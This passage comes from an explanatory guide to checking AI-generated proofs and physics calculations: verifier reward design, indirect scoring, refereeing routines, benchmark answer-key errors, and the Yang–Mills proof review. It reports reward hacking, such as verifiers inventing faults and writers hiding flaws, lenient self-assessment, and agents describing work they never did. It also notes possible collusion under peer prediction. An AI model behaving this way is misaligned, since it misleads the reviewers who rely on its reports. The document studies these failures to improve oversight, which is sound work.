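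The verifier reads a proof, lists the faults it finds and predicts the score. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, its reward is

R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

R_format is 1 if the report has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Training makes reports with high rewards more likely.

This scheme has a serious weakness because it compares only the scores. Suppose a proof divides by zero in line 12 and the experts gave it 0. A verifier that points out the division and predicts 0 earns the full reward of 1. A verifier that overlooks the division, wrongly reports that line 3 omits a case, and predicts 0 also earns 1. Training therefore encourages inventing a fault as strongly as finding the real one. A person who checked the second report would find the objection baseless and might conclude that the proof was correct.

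Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the reports too, asking whether each fault existed and whether it justified the score. They used these grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, and included its grade in the reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

If the meta-verifier grades the complaint about line 3 as 0, the whole reward is now 0, even though the predicted score was right. Adding the meta-verifier made the explanations more faithful, raising the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself measured this gain, so experts might have found a smaller one.

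The next step was to train a model to write proofs. Shao and colleagues found that when it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same answer, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They responded by rewarding honest self-assessment. The writer produces a proof and a report on it, and receives

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z).

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is high if the writer's own score agrees with the verifier's and the meta-verifier finds the report accurate. The next table gives the reward in five cases, assuming the layout is correct.

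| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's report | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Declares the proof correct | 0 |
| 0 | Describes the fatal flaw accurately | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | Declares the proof correct | At most 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Describes the minor faults accurately | 0.62 |
| 1 | Recognises that the proof is correct | 1 |

The writer always gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and a higher reward still for repairing it. But these rewards depend on the verifier's score, so if the verifier misses an error, the writer gets the highest reward by missing it too.

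The same risk affects the data used to improve the verifier. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human scoring with automatic scoring. The verifier generated several reports on each new proof, and the meta-verifier voted on whether the faults in them were real. A proof received a low score if enough reports with confirmed faults agreed on that score, and a score of 1 if no fault was confirmed. The remaining proofs were discarded or went to human experts. In quality checks, the automatic scores agreed well with experts' judgements. Still, if no report identified a proof's error, the proof would enter the training data as correct and train the verifier to overlook that error again.

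For the hardest problems, the finished system starts with 64 candidate proofs and writes 64 reports checking each one, or 4,096 in total, before it revises anything. It then revises for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks. Experts confirmed that it fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the system usually identified the real faults in its work.

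These are short proofs of results that others had already proved. Sixty-four reports from one model are also worth far less than 64 independent opinions, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

### Two scores that need no answer key

Both kinds of verifier judge a proof by reading it. Researchers have also proposed indirect scores, and a puzzle illustrates two of them. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a fixed circle of radius 3 until it returns to its starting point. How many full turns does it make? The answer is 4, because its centre travels around a circle of radius 4, whose circumference is four times that of the rolling circle. Most people answer 3, the ratio of the radii. In general, a circle of radius r rolling around a fixed circle of radius R makes R/r + 1 turns.

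Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, propose Consequence-Based Utility. The idea is that a correct solution should help a model solve similar problems. They show a model the original question and one candidate solution, ask it related questions whose answers are known, and compute

U = correct attempts at the related questions ÷ all attempts.

Suppose there are two related questions. In one, a circle of radius 1 rolls around a circle of radius 5, and the answer is 6. In the other, the radii are 2 and 6, and the answer is 4. The model reads a solution to the original question, then attempts each related question four times. After reading the correct solution, it gets seven of the eight attempts right, so U = 0.875. After reading the solution that takes the ratio of the radii, it usually answers 5 and 3 and gets only two right, so U = 0.25. The correct solution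 ranks higher, although nobody has checked the answer to the original question.

A wrong solution can still score well if the related questions don't expose its mistake. Suppose a third candidate argues that the number of turns is R/r + r. This rule gives the right answer for the original puzzle, 4, and for every related question in which the rolling circle has radius 1. It fails on the question with radii 2 and 6, where it gives 5 instead of 4. A solution with the right method but a slip in its last line could also score well, because the model would copy the method and avoid the slip. If the model can solve the related questions without help, all the candidates may get similar scores.

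Son and colleagues tested Consequence-Based Utility on research-level problems written by mathematicians. Each original problem had nine AI-generated solutions, four right and five wrong, so choosing at random would find a right one 44% of the time. When the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B graded the solutions directly, its top choice was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 76.3% when it used Consequence-Based Utility. The direct method graded every solution 64 times so that both methods used about the same amount of compute. The gain varied between models, and Qwen3-235B placed fewer right solutions in its top five with Consequence-Based Utility than with direct grading.

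The top choice was still wrong about a quarter of the time. The method also needs related questions with short, known answers, and the researchers paid about $600 for each problem with its variants and solutions. The method is more useful for deciding which of several attempts to read first than for accepting one. A gap in a long proof that affects only a rare special case may not change the answers to the related questions.

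Peer prediction rates people or models by how well they predict one another's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen's *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* illustrates this with the rolling circle problem, and notes that the setters of the 1982 SAT, an American college admissions test, got it wrong. Each participant answers the question and predicts the other's answer. Suppose Alice answers 4 and predicts that Bob will answer 3, while Bob answers 3 and predicts that Alice will too. Only Alice's prediction is correct, so the method rates her as better informed. The reasoning is that someone who understands the problem can also see the tempting mistake, but someone who makes the mistake doesn't realize it is one and so expects others to give the same answer.

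The simple rule doesn't take into account whether an answer is true. If Alice had answered 7 and still predicted that Bob would answer 3, the rule would still have favoured Alice. Qiu and colleagues explain that the method provably works only under the strong assumptions that participants answer honestly, start from the same beliefs and update them perfectly on what they know. A model trained to win could predict its rival's answer honestly but answer the question at random, so that its rival couldn't predict its answer.

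To prevent this, they consider a version in which a third participant, Carol, uses Alice's answer to predict Bob's. Alice scores higher if her answer helps Carol, so random answers are no longer rewarded. But Alice then has no reason to report something only she knows, which might be the one fatal flaw in a proof. The participants could also collude. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group to make both problems less likely, but say they are not satisfied with this solution. Peer prediction may eventually help to decide which AI referee to trust on a yes-or-no question about a lemma, but it cannot yet replace checking the lemma.

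### How AI referees go wrong

An AI referee may invent errors. Training encourages this if it rewards only the right verdict, and Son and colleagues cite an earlier report in which some models claimed false counterexamples. A simple check often exposes an invented error. The line that the model quotes may not be in the manuscript, or the counterexample may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The model may also report a different fatal error each time it reads the same proof. Some of these errors may be real, but none deserves belief until someone has confirmed it.

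A model's leniency towards its own work is harder to notice, because it produces a clean report. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed it in computational science, where execution logs make dishonest claims easier to detect than in a written proof. They had nine AI agents each write 15 follow-up papers on problems chosen by scientists. Whenever an agent stopped, they restarted it and had it assess its own work, for up to five rounds or until it judged the paper complete. Even so, 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Lee and colleagues identify lenient self-verification as one of the recurring weaknesses behind these failures.

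The check itself may also have been lenient, because GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own. Its papers passed most often, 11 times out of 15. This may be because it is one of the strongest models, but a reviewer would want a different model to confirm the result. The usual sign of leniency is that a model approves its own proof in the original conversation but finds faults when given only the text in a fresh session.

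Corrupted input can mislead a careful referee, as the missing bar in OpenAI's chapter on quantum games did. Lee and colleagues used a dedicated program to convert their source papers from PDF to plain text before giving them to the agents, because PDFs can be harder for agents to understand. But conversion can introduce new mistakes, especially in formulas. If an objection depends on a single sign, bar or subscript, the reader should check the typeset page.

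Fluent writing can lead a referee to accept a step that nobody has justified. Kevin Buzzard told Fortune in July 2026 that language models tend to bridge gaps in long proofs with plausible-sounding filler. He also doubted that AI could yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since made that doubt out of date, but written proofs can still contain such filler. Son and colleagues cite a researcher who sometimes needed days to supply details that GPT-5 had skipped. They also note that confident, authoritative language and other stylistic features mislead AI judges. A referee report that praises or paraphrases a proof without rebuilding its hardest step is a warning sign. So is a verdict that changes when someone removes the author's name and phrases such as "by a standard argument".

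### A routine for using them

The following routine is designed to get specific objections from the models and leave people with as little as possible to check.

1. **Prepare the text.** Use the source file of the paper if the author will share it. Otherwise, compare the main formulas in the extracted text with the typeset page. Remove names, affiliations and any description of how important or certain the result is.
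2. **Search for counterexamples.** Give the model each main theorem and lemma separately, without its proof, and ask for an explicit counterexample. Check every assumption and the conclusion by hand or with a short program.
3. **Referee the proof in a fresh session.** The model should not see the conversation in which another model wrote the proof, and it should preferably come from a different company. Ask it which steps the theorem depends on, then have it derive each of these steps in full. For every fault, require the exact line, the reason it fails and what it does to the theorem.
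4. **Look up the citations.** Open the source of each outside result that the proof relies on, as when refereeing by hand.
5. **Check the objections.** Give each objection and the relevant passage to another fresh session, and ask whether the fault exists and how serious it is. A person then examines the objections that survive, along with any rejected ones that would sink the theorem.
6. **Revise with one referee and test with another.** Keep at least one model out of the revisions, and use it only on the final version.
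7. **Measure the referee.** Insert some errors into a copy of the proof, or of a similar proof known to be right, and count how many the model finds. Run it on the sound version to count false alarms.
8. **Record the result.** Add the model and version, the instructions and the number of runs to the record of the review, along with every objection.

The seventh step gives a rough idea of how far a reviewer can trust a clean report. If the model finds seven of ten planted errors, a reviewer can estimate that it misses about 30% of errors of that kind. It probably misses a larger share of natural errors, since the author and perhaps other models have already removed the easy ones. Besides changed signs, the planted errors should therefore include faults like those that human referees find in AI-generated proofs, such as a real theorem cited with one assumption missing.

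If two sessions disagree about an objection, the reviewer can ask each to reply to the other's reasons, which is an informal version of debate. The disagreement often depends on one inequality or one sentence in a cited paper, which the reviewer can check without reading the rest of the proof. If the dispute never narrows to something a person can check, the reviewer should record that part of the proof as incompletely verified, even if one session sounds more convincing.

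## Checking a calculation in theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists spend much of their time calculating. They start from equations that describe a system, simplify them when they can't find an exact solution, and derive a formula or a number. They could in principle write the derivation in Lean, but they rarely do, because much of what makes it acceptable to other physicists is never written down.

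Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) write in *Theoretical physics benchmark (TPBench)* that physicists, unlike mathematicians, may not state exactly when a result holds, because colleagues know, for example, that a conventionally defined coupling constant (the number that sets how strongly particles interact) cannot be as large as 1,000. Many approximations also lack a proven limit on their error. In perturbation theory, physicists expand a quantity in powers of a small coupling g and keep the first few terms. The full series often converges only at g = 0, so they use the size of the next term as a rough guide to the error. The series also misses some effects entirely. For example, e^(−1/g) is about 0.00005 when g = 0.1, but every term of its expansion in powers of g is zero.

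A formal proof would need an explicit assumption or a theorem for each of these steps, and often nobody has proved the theorem. Physicists therefore rely on partial checks.

### What each check catches

A collision between two balls is enough to show how the checks work. A ball of mass m and speed v hits a stationary ball of mass M head-on, and no energy is lost. Afterwards the first ball has velocity u and the second has velocity w:

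u = (m − M)v/(m + M), w = 2mv/(m + M).

Suppose that an AI system gives this answer instead:

u = (m² − M²)v/(m² + M²), w = 2m²v/(m² + M²).

The units are right, since the masses cancel and leave a speed. The known limits are right too. If the masses are equal, the first ball stops and the second moves off at speed v. If the second ball is enormously heavy, the first bounces back at speed v. If the first is enormously heavy, the second moves off at 2v.

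We can find the mistake by checking whether momentum is conserved. With m = 2, M = 1 and v = 1, the momentum before the collision is 2. The wrong formulas give u = 0.6 and w = 1.6, so the momentum afterwards would be 2 × 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.8. The correct formulas give u = 1/3 and w = 4/3, so the momentum afterwards is 2 × 1/3 + 4/3 = 2.

A tester who tried only equal masses would have missed the error, because the right and wrong formulas agree when the masses are equal. Simple or symmetrical values often hide errors this way, so random values are safer. One can also test a single line of algebra by putting the same random numbers into both sides and seeing whether the results match.

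A second derivation can start from the point of view of an observer moving with the balls' centre of mass, at speed mv/(m + M). For this observer, each ball reverses direction and keeps its speed. In the original frame, the second ball therefore ends up moving at twice the observer's speed, which is the correct w. A slip in the first derivation is unlikely to recur in such a different one. But both derivations assume that the collision loses no energy, so both give the wrong answer if the balls are made of putty.

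| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Units | A lost mass or length; a sum of unlike quantities | Wrong signs, and wrong factors such as 2 or π |
| Known limits | Errors that survive in a simple special case | Errors that vanish in that case |
| Symmetries and conservation laws | Results that break the law | Wrong results that obey it, such as the first ball passing straight through the second |
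| Numerical evaluation at random points | Algebraic slips between two expressions | A wrong starting equation; failures at rare special values |
| Second derivation by another route | Slips and bad steps in either route | Any assumption that both routes share |

Theorists often set the speed of light and Planck's constant to 1, which weakens the units check because it can no longer detect a missing factor of either. The other checks are easy to automate once someone has written them down. Automating them matters when an AI system keeps revising its work, as Claude did in Schwartz's calculation, because a program can repeat every check on each new draft.

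### The gluon amplitude

In February 2026, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues used most of these checks on a formula that an AI model had guessed. Their paper, *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, is about scattering amplitudes of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A scattering amplitude is a number from which physicists compute the probability that particles will interact in a particular way. Each gluon has positive or negative helicity, which describes its spin relative to its motion, and the physicists studied the case in which exactly one gluon has negative helicity. They worked at "tree level", which keeps only the simplest diagrams of the interaction.

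Textbook arguments suggest that this amplitude is zero. Each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector, and every term in the amplitude contains the dot product of each such vector with either another polarisation vector or a momentum. The polarisation vectors can be chosen so that their dot products with each other are all zero, so a nonzero term would need a separate momentum for each of the n vectors. The diagrams supply at most n − 2 momenta, so every term is zero.

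Guevara and colleagues show that the amplitude can be nonzero when the momenta satisfy an alignment condition they call half-collinear, which makes the clever choice impossible. The condition requires complex-valued momenta or a hypothetical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space, so no experiment can test the result directly. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) still derives a zero amplitude for ordinary momenta and notes the half-collinear exception. A referee who compared the new formula with the textbook result without checking the textbook's assumptions would have rejected a correct paper.

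OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) explains who did what. The physicists worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand, by which point the expression had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro found much shorter forms for a particular range of momenta, spotted a pattern in them and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then reasoned for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The physicists spent another week taking the solution apart and checking it by hand, according to Harvard University's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*

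The four-gluon case is small enough to follow. Two numbers, ω and z, describe each gluon's momentum, and sgᵢⱼ is the sign (+1 or −1) of ωᵢωⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ). Gluon 1 has negative helicity. The amplitude, after removing some standard factors, is

A₁₂₃₄ = ½(sg₂₃ sg₄₁ + sg₁₂ sg₃₄),

and the shorter form is

A₁₂₃₄ = ¼(sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁).

Let gluon 1 have ω = −3 and z = 2, and let the other three each have ω = 1, with z = 5, 1 and 0. The values of ω and the values of ωz each add up to zero, as conservation of momentum requires. All four signs are +1, and both forms give 1.

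The short formula applies only where one gluon decays into the others, which here means that ω is negative only for gluon 1. For other momenta, sg₁₂ and sg₄₁ can be +1 while sg₂₃ and sg₃₄ are −1, in which case the full expression gives −1 and the short formula gives 0. Quoting the short formula without its range would therefore be a mistake, and tests inside that range could not reveal it.

Guevara and colleagues list five conditions that the amplitudes must satisfy:

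- **Cyclicity:** moving the first gluon in the order to the end changes nothing.
- **Reflection:** reversing the order multiplies the amplitude by (−1)ⁿ.
- **U(1) decoupling:** if gluon 1 stays in place and the others rotate through their positions, the amplitudes add up to zero.
- **Kleiss–Kuijf relations:** certain other sums over orderings are also zero.
- **Weinberg's soft theorem:** as one gluon's energy goes to zero, the amplitude becomes the one for n − 1 gluons multiplied by a known factor.

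The numbers above satisfy U(1) decoupling, since the three orderings A₁₂₃₄ = 1, A₁₃₄₂ = 0 and A₁₄₂₃ = −1 add up to zero. The short formula also agrees with the soft theorem. When the momentum of gluon 4 goes to zero, the factor ½(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁) is what the theorem predicts, and ½(sg₁₂ + sg₂₃) is the three-gluon amplitude.

These conditions could not establish the formula without the hand-worked cases, because a formula that gave twice the correct amplitude for every number of gluons would also satisfy all five. Only a direct calculation of some amplitude would rule it out. The hand-worked cases weren't enough either, because a pattern can hold for several cases and then stop. For example, if every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, one to five points divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31. Similarly, a gluon formula with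 an extra term that first appears at seven gluons would have agreed with every case the physicists had calculated.

The proof closes this gap with the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard procedure that builds each amplitude from smaller ones and is equivalent to adding up all the diagrams. In the range where the formula applies, all but one term in the recursion vanish for any number of gluons. The remaining term can be rewritten as the proposed formula.

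Guevara and colleagues had calculated the small cases using a version of the same recursion, so agreement between those cases and the proof could not have revealed a mistake in how the recursion was set up. Checking the five conditions could have, because they apply to gluon amplitudes regardless of the method of calculation. A follow-up, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), extends the result to gravitons, the particles thought to carry gravity. It uses the same argument about half-collinear momenta, so it adds little independent support for that argument.

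### Simulations that run but contain the wrong physics

Many results in theoretical physics come from a program rather than a formula. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations*, asked AI models to reproduce figures from 21 published articles about systems of many interacting quantum particles. In each of the 100 tasks, the model had to write the simulation from the article's text. The researchers consider formal languages such as Lean highly impractical for this kind of work at present.

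Using a simple loop of running and repairing the program, most models produced a working program less than half the time. Programs that ran could still be wrong. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 had to simulate electrons on a pair of linked chains. One of its programs used the wrong number of electrons. Another defined the electrons' movement between sites incorrectly, which made the Hamiltonian, the operator that represents the system's energy, non-Hermitian. An isolated quantum system needs a Hermitian Hamiltonian, because otherwise its energies may not be real numbers and its probabilities may not keep adding up to 1.

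The two mistakes need different checks. Someone who hasn't read the article could catch the faulty movement term by testing whether the Hamiltonian is Hermitian. The program with the wrong number of electrons would pass that test, because it describes a possible system, though not the one in the article. Catching that mistake requires comparing the program with the article.

Deng and colleagues built a system called PhysVEC that does both. One AI agent writes the program in separate blocks, and another tests whether each block runs. A third compares the physical set-up with a human-written checklist, then alters the program to see whether it behaves as physical principles require. Finally, it increases the precision of the calculation until the answer stops changing. This last test can show that the program has solved its equations accurately, but a program that solves the wrong equations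 will pass it too. The models used in the PhysVEC experiments are now old, and newer ones probably write fewer programs that crash. Their programs still need to be compared with the checklist, because you can't tell from a program's output alone that it is simulating the wrong system.

### When the answer key is wrong

Most tests of AI models in physics compare the model's answer with an expert's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI agents this way on 50 problems that specialists supplied from their own research. As far as anyone knew, none of the answers had been published. A leading expert could typically solve one of the problems in a day or less without AI, but most physicists would struggle with those outside their own area.

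One problem is to calculate the Page time, a time scale in the theory of how black holes release information. A published paper covers a similar system in five dimensions, but the problem is about the four-dimensional version. One of the paper's authors took about a day to adapt the calculation. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, which makes automatic marking unreliable. Chandra and colleagues therefore gave the agents specific values to substitute and marked the resulting numbers. They ran each agent once with web search and once without.

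| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost of the 50 problems with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 at list prices |

Astra cost $2.33 per problem on average. With web search, it missed only one problem, which was to find a differential equation that produces a curve shown in the problem. No other agent solved that one either. The intended answer uses fractional derivatives and a time delay, which stretches the usual meaning of "differential equation".

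According to Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Astra's score was initially lower, at nearly 90%. The researchers then gave the model the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, but Astra pointed to subtle errors in those solutions instead. The experts agreed, corrected their answers, and found that Astra's had been right. One of them, Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, now has Astra check one of his old papers each day, and it comments on nearly every one.

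The method could only reveal an error if Astra's answer differed from the expert's. If both had made the same mistake, the problem would have counted as solved. The marking also covered only the final number, so some of the 49 correct answers may have come from faulty derivations.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues at Yale (2026) found the same trouble on a larger scale. They had physicists re-examine answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On four of these benchmarks, the physicists reviewed all 250 questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of runs had been marked wrong. The model had made a real physics error in only 12 of them, or about 5%. In 143 cases the question or the reference answer was defective, and in the other 95 the marking program had rejected a correct answer. Across all six benchmarks, 19 of 308 supposed errors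 were the model's.

Some of the rejected answers differed from the key only in form. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight P. The model's answer was P/(3√6), and the key had √6P/18. These are equal, but the marking program gave no credit. Another question gave the strength of a magnetic interaction without specifying how to define the spins. Two standard conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so the question had no single right answer.

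That question came from CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems. Epoch AI reports that experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each challenge. Even so, the Yale physicists attributed 21 of the 26 CritPt errors they classified to the question or the answer key, and five to the model.

The model's real errors resembled those that students make. In one problem, it found the three numbers it was supposed to add, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead. In another, it concluded that a material was superconducting for all allowed settings, overlooking the one in which electrons cannot move between sites. In three of four attempts at a third problem, it copied a minus sign from a paper that calculates a related but different quantity. Trying the extreme values would have caught the superconductivity error, and an independent derivation might have caught the sign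 error. Neither check would necessarily have caught the reciprocal error, because the physics was correct and the model had answered a different question.

An expert's answer is better treated as another calculation, with its own error rate. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 of the reference answers were wrong or physically impossible. Suppose reference answers are wrong 16% of the time, a model is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 questions, only the reference answer would be wrong in 152 and only the model in 42, so when exactly one of them is wrong, it is the model 22% of the time. When the two disagree, the reviewer should look for the step where the calculations diverge, without assuming which one is right.

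### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Yeadon and colleagues also looked for solutions that reached the correct answer through a false step. After correcting the faulty answer keys, they collected 237 step-by-step solutions by three AI models to 79 of the questions. Physicists and AI models independently looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which proposals came from physicists and which from models. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained a false step. This can happen because an error cancels out, or because the model remembers or guesses the answer. It may not matter much in a test, but other physicists may reuse an intermediate formula from a research paper, and that formula may be wrong.

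Eight AI models then looked for errors in the solutions, with and without being given the correct answer. Having the correct answer helped the models a lot when a solution's final answer was wrong. There was no sign that it helped when the final answer was right but the reasoning contained an error.

The researchers also gave seven of the models wrong answers and presented them as correct. When the wrong answer matched a faulty solution's own, the models flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they had the true answer. When the wrong answer accompanied a sound solution, the models flagged 58 points more of the sound solutions. In 83% of these new false alarms, they placed the supposed error in the middle of the reasoning. A wrong reference answer can thus lead an AI referee to invent a specific error in a correct derivation. A reviewer who wants a model to check the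 reasoning should withhold the expected answer, at least for the first reading.

### A calculation that may answer the wrong question

In 2025, the physicist Steve Hsu published a paper in *Physics Letters B* whose main idea came from GPT-5. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that each state in a combination of states evolves as it would alone. Some physicists have proposed nonlinear versions. The paper uses the Tomonaga–Schwinger formalism to derive conditions for such a theory to be compatible with relativity. This formalism lets time advance separately in different regions of space, and the theory is consistent only if the order in which distant regions advance does not affect the result.

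Hsu had some models propose steps and others check them. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, and added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final checks. Hsu compares such models to a "brilliant but unreliable genius" and warns that non-experts who use them for frontier research are likely to produce a lot of subtly wrong work.

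A fellow physicist thinks that the algebra in Hsu's paper may be right but does not answer the paper's question. In the blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), the critic first objected that the question was old. In 1990 Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown that nonlinear changes to quantum mechanics would allow signals to travel faster than light. After a closer reading, the critic added the more serious objection that the paper's conditions detect the wrong property. They rule out theories in which distant regions affect each other directly, whether or not the theory is linear, but allow nonlinear theories in which all influences are local.

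Hsu replied in the comments that a nonlinear model by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran fails the paper's conditions, so the conditions may be "more powerful than you think". As Hsu understands it, Kaplan and Rajendran believe their model escapes the 1990 argument. Hsu added that physicists still propose such theories, that proving a whole class of theories impossible is notoriously hard, and that the question deserves careful study from the perspective of quantum field theory.

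The reply answers the complaint about novelty better than the objection about the conditions. One nonlinear model that fails the test doesn't show that the test detects nonlinearity, since the model may fail for another reason. Following the known-limits check, someone could settle the matter more directly by taking a simple theory that is nonlinear but local, of the kind the 1990 argument rules out, and checking it against each of the paper's conditions. If the theory satisfies them all, the critic is right about what the conditions miss.

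Several AI models checked the paper, and it passed a journal's review, but neither is good evidence on this point. A model asked to verify a derivation will mostly look for steps that don't follow. The critic also gave the paper to newer models. Gemini 3.0 praised it as a breakthrough until the critic mentioned the earlier work, while GPT-5.1 noticed that it added nothing new. None of the models noticed the mismatch between the conditions and the theories they were meant to test. Those models are now a year old, and today's may do better, but the reviewer can also give a model a more useful task by asking it, before it sees the derivation, for simple examples that the result should accept or reject. A person can then test the result on those examples.

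## Judging a physical theory that no experiment can yet test

A physical theory can fail because its mathematics is inconsistent, or because the mathematics is consistent but doesn't describe our world. A proof can settle whether the mathematics is consistent, but finding out whether it describes our world normally takes an experiment. When no experiment is available, reviewers need to keep these two questions separate, especially now that AI systems have become so good at the mathematics.

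### What the Yang–Mills proof settles

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published a theory that seemed to predict particles with charge but no mass, which do not exist in nature. Yang recalled in 2019 that they published it anyway because it was beautiful, and because field theory still lacked a precise mathematical description, so later work might remove the problem (DoNews, 2026, *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?*). Wolfgang Pauli had obtained similar results earlier but chose not to publish them. Physicists later found ways around the difficulty, and according to *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026), theories of this type now describe every fundamental force except gravity. Experiments at the largest particle accelerators support their predictions (Antipov, 2026, *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*).

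Nobody had proved that the quantum version of the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object. Physicists often calculate by replacing space and time with a grid of points and making the grid finer. One way to prove that the quantum version exists is to show that the answers approach definite limits as the spacing between points shrinks to zero, and that these limits obey a list of axioms. Two of the axioms are that the predictions must agree with special relativity and that no state may have less energy than empty space.

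On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "raw research data" and says that outside experts, called shepherds, would organise groups to understand them. David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on Yang–Mills theory, chaired a committee of five physicists for this result. The committee held back the written proof and began with the Lean version. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, puts the written proof at 1,147 pages. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, wrote on 3 November that they were comparing the definitions in the Lean version with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

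The comparison revealed that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, Douglas and colleagues reported on 25 November. They wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's construction passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

A test can easily be too weak. A theory of particles that never interact can satisfy the usual axioms, so proving only that some theory satisfies them would be uninteresting. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* describes a separate formal statement of the Yang–Mills problem with a similar defect. The statement doesn't require the quantum theory to have any connection to Yang–Mills theory or to relativity, so a two-dimensional toy model can satisfy it.

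The proof solves only part of the Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The problem also requires a proof that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that every state other than empty space has an energy of at least some fixed positive amount. A mass gap would help explain why the strong nuclear force has a short range even though gluons have no mass.

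The result changes little in everyday physics. 4gravitons notes that physicists already had well-tested approximations and simulations, and that a rigorous definition would matter mainly in a disputed case where sceptics wanted a complete proof. The proof also doesn't make it more likely that gluons exist, because the evidence for them comes from accelerators. The prize problem covers an infinite family of theories, one for each of certain symmetry groups. The strong force uses the group SU(3). A proof for SU(17) would be equally good mathematics, but no known force uses that group.

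A theory can also succeed before anyone has fully defined it. The Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles, has made extraordinarily successful predictions, but its definition is still incomplete. In OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, the physicist Nathaniel Craig describes work with GPT-6 Astra on a candidate definition.

Besides pure Yang–Mills theory, OpenAI's announcement covered quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks, and a grand unified theory that could describe the Standard Model at very small distances, according to DoNews. The committee released the rest of its material on 25 November, marked as unassessed. If the proof for the grand unified theory holds up, it will show that such a theory is possible. Evidence that such a theory describes nature would have to come from elsewhere. For example, many grand unified theories predict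 that protons decay, but physicists have not observed this.

### Support without an experiment

A theory of quantum gravity would reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In string theory, particles are vibrations of tiny strings, while in loop quantum gravity, space comes in discrete pieces. Physicists expect the effects that would distinguish such theories to become strong at energies about 10¹⁵ times those of the Large Hadron Collider. They can test some proposals indirectly, but no experiment has yet given evidence for any of them.

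Many string theorists have trusted their theory even though no experiment can yet test it. In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), the philosopher Richard Dawid gives three arguments that could justify some of this trust.

The no-alternatives argument is that physicists have searched hard for an alternative to the theory and found none, which suggests that few exist. The track-record argument is that earlier theories in the same tradition had similar support and later passed experimental tests. Dawid's leading example is the Standard Model. Physicists found its last missing particle, the Higgs boson, in 2012, nearly fifty years after predicting it. The argument from unexpected explanation is that the theory explains things nobody designed it to explain. String theory began as a theory of the strong force, and physicists later noticed that it contains a particle with the properties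 expected of the graviton.

Dawid needs the arguments to work together. A search for alternative theories may fail because none exist or because they are too hard to find. The track record is supposed to show that physicists' searches have usually been good enough.

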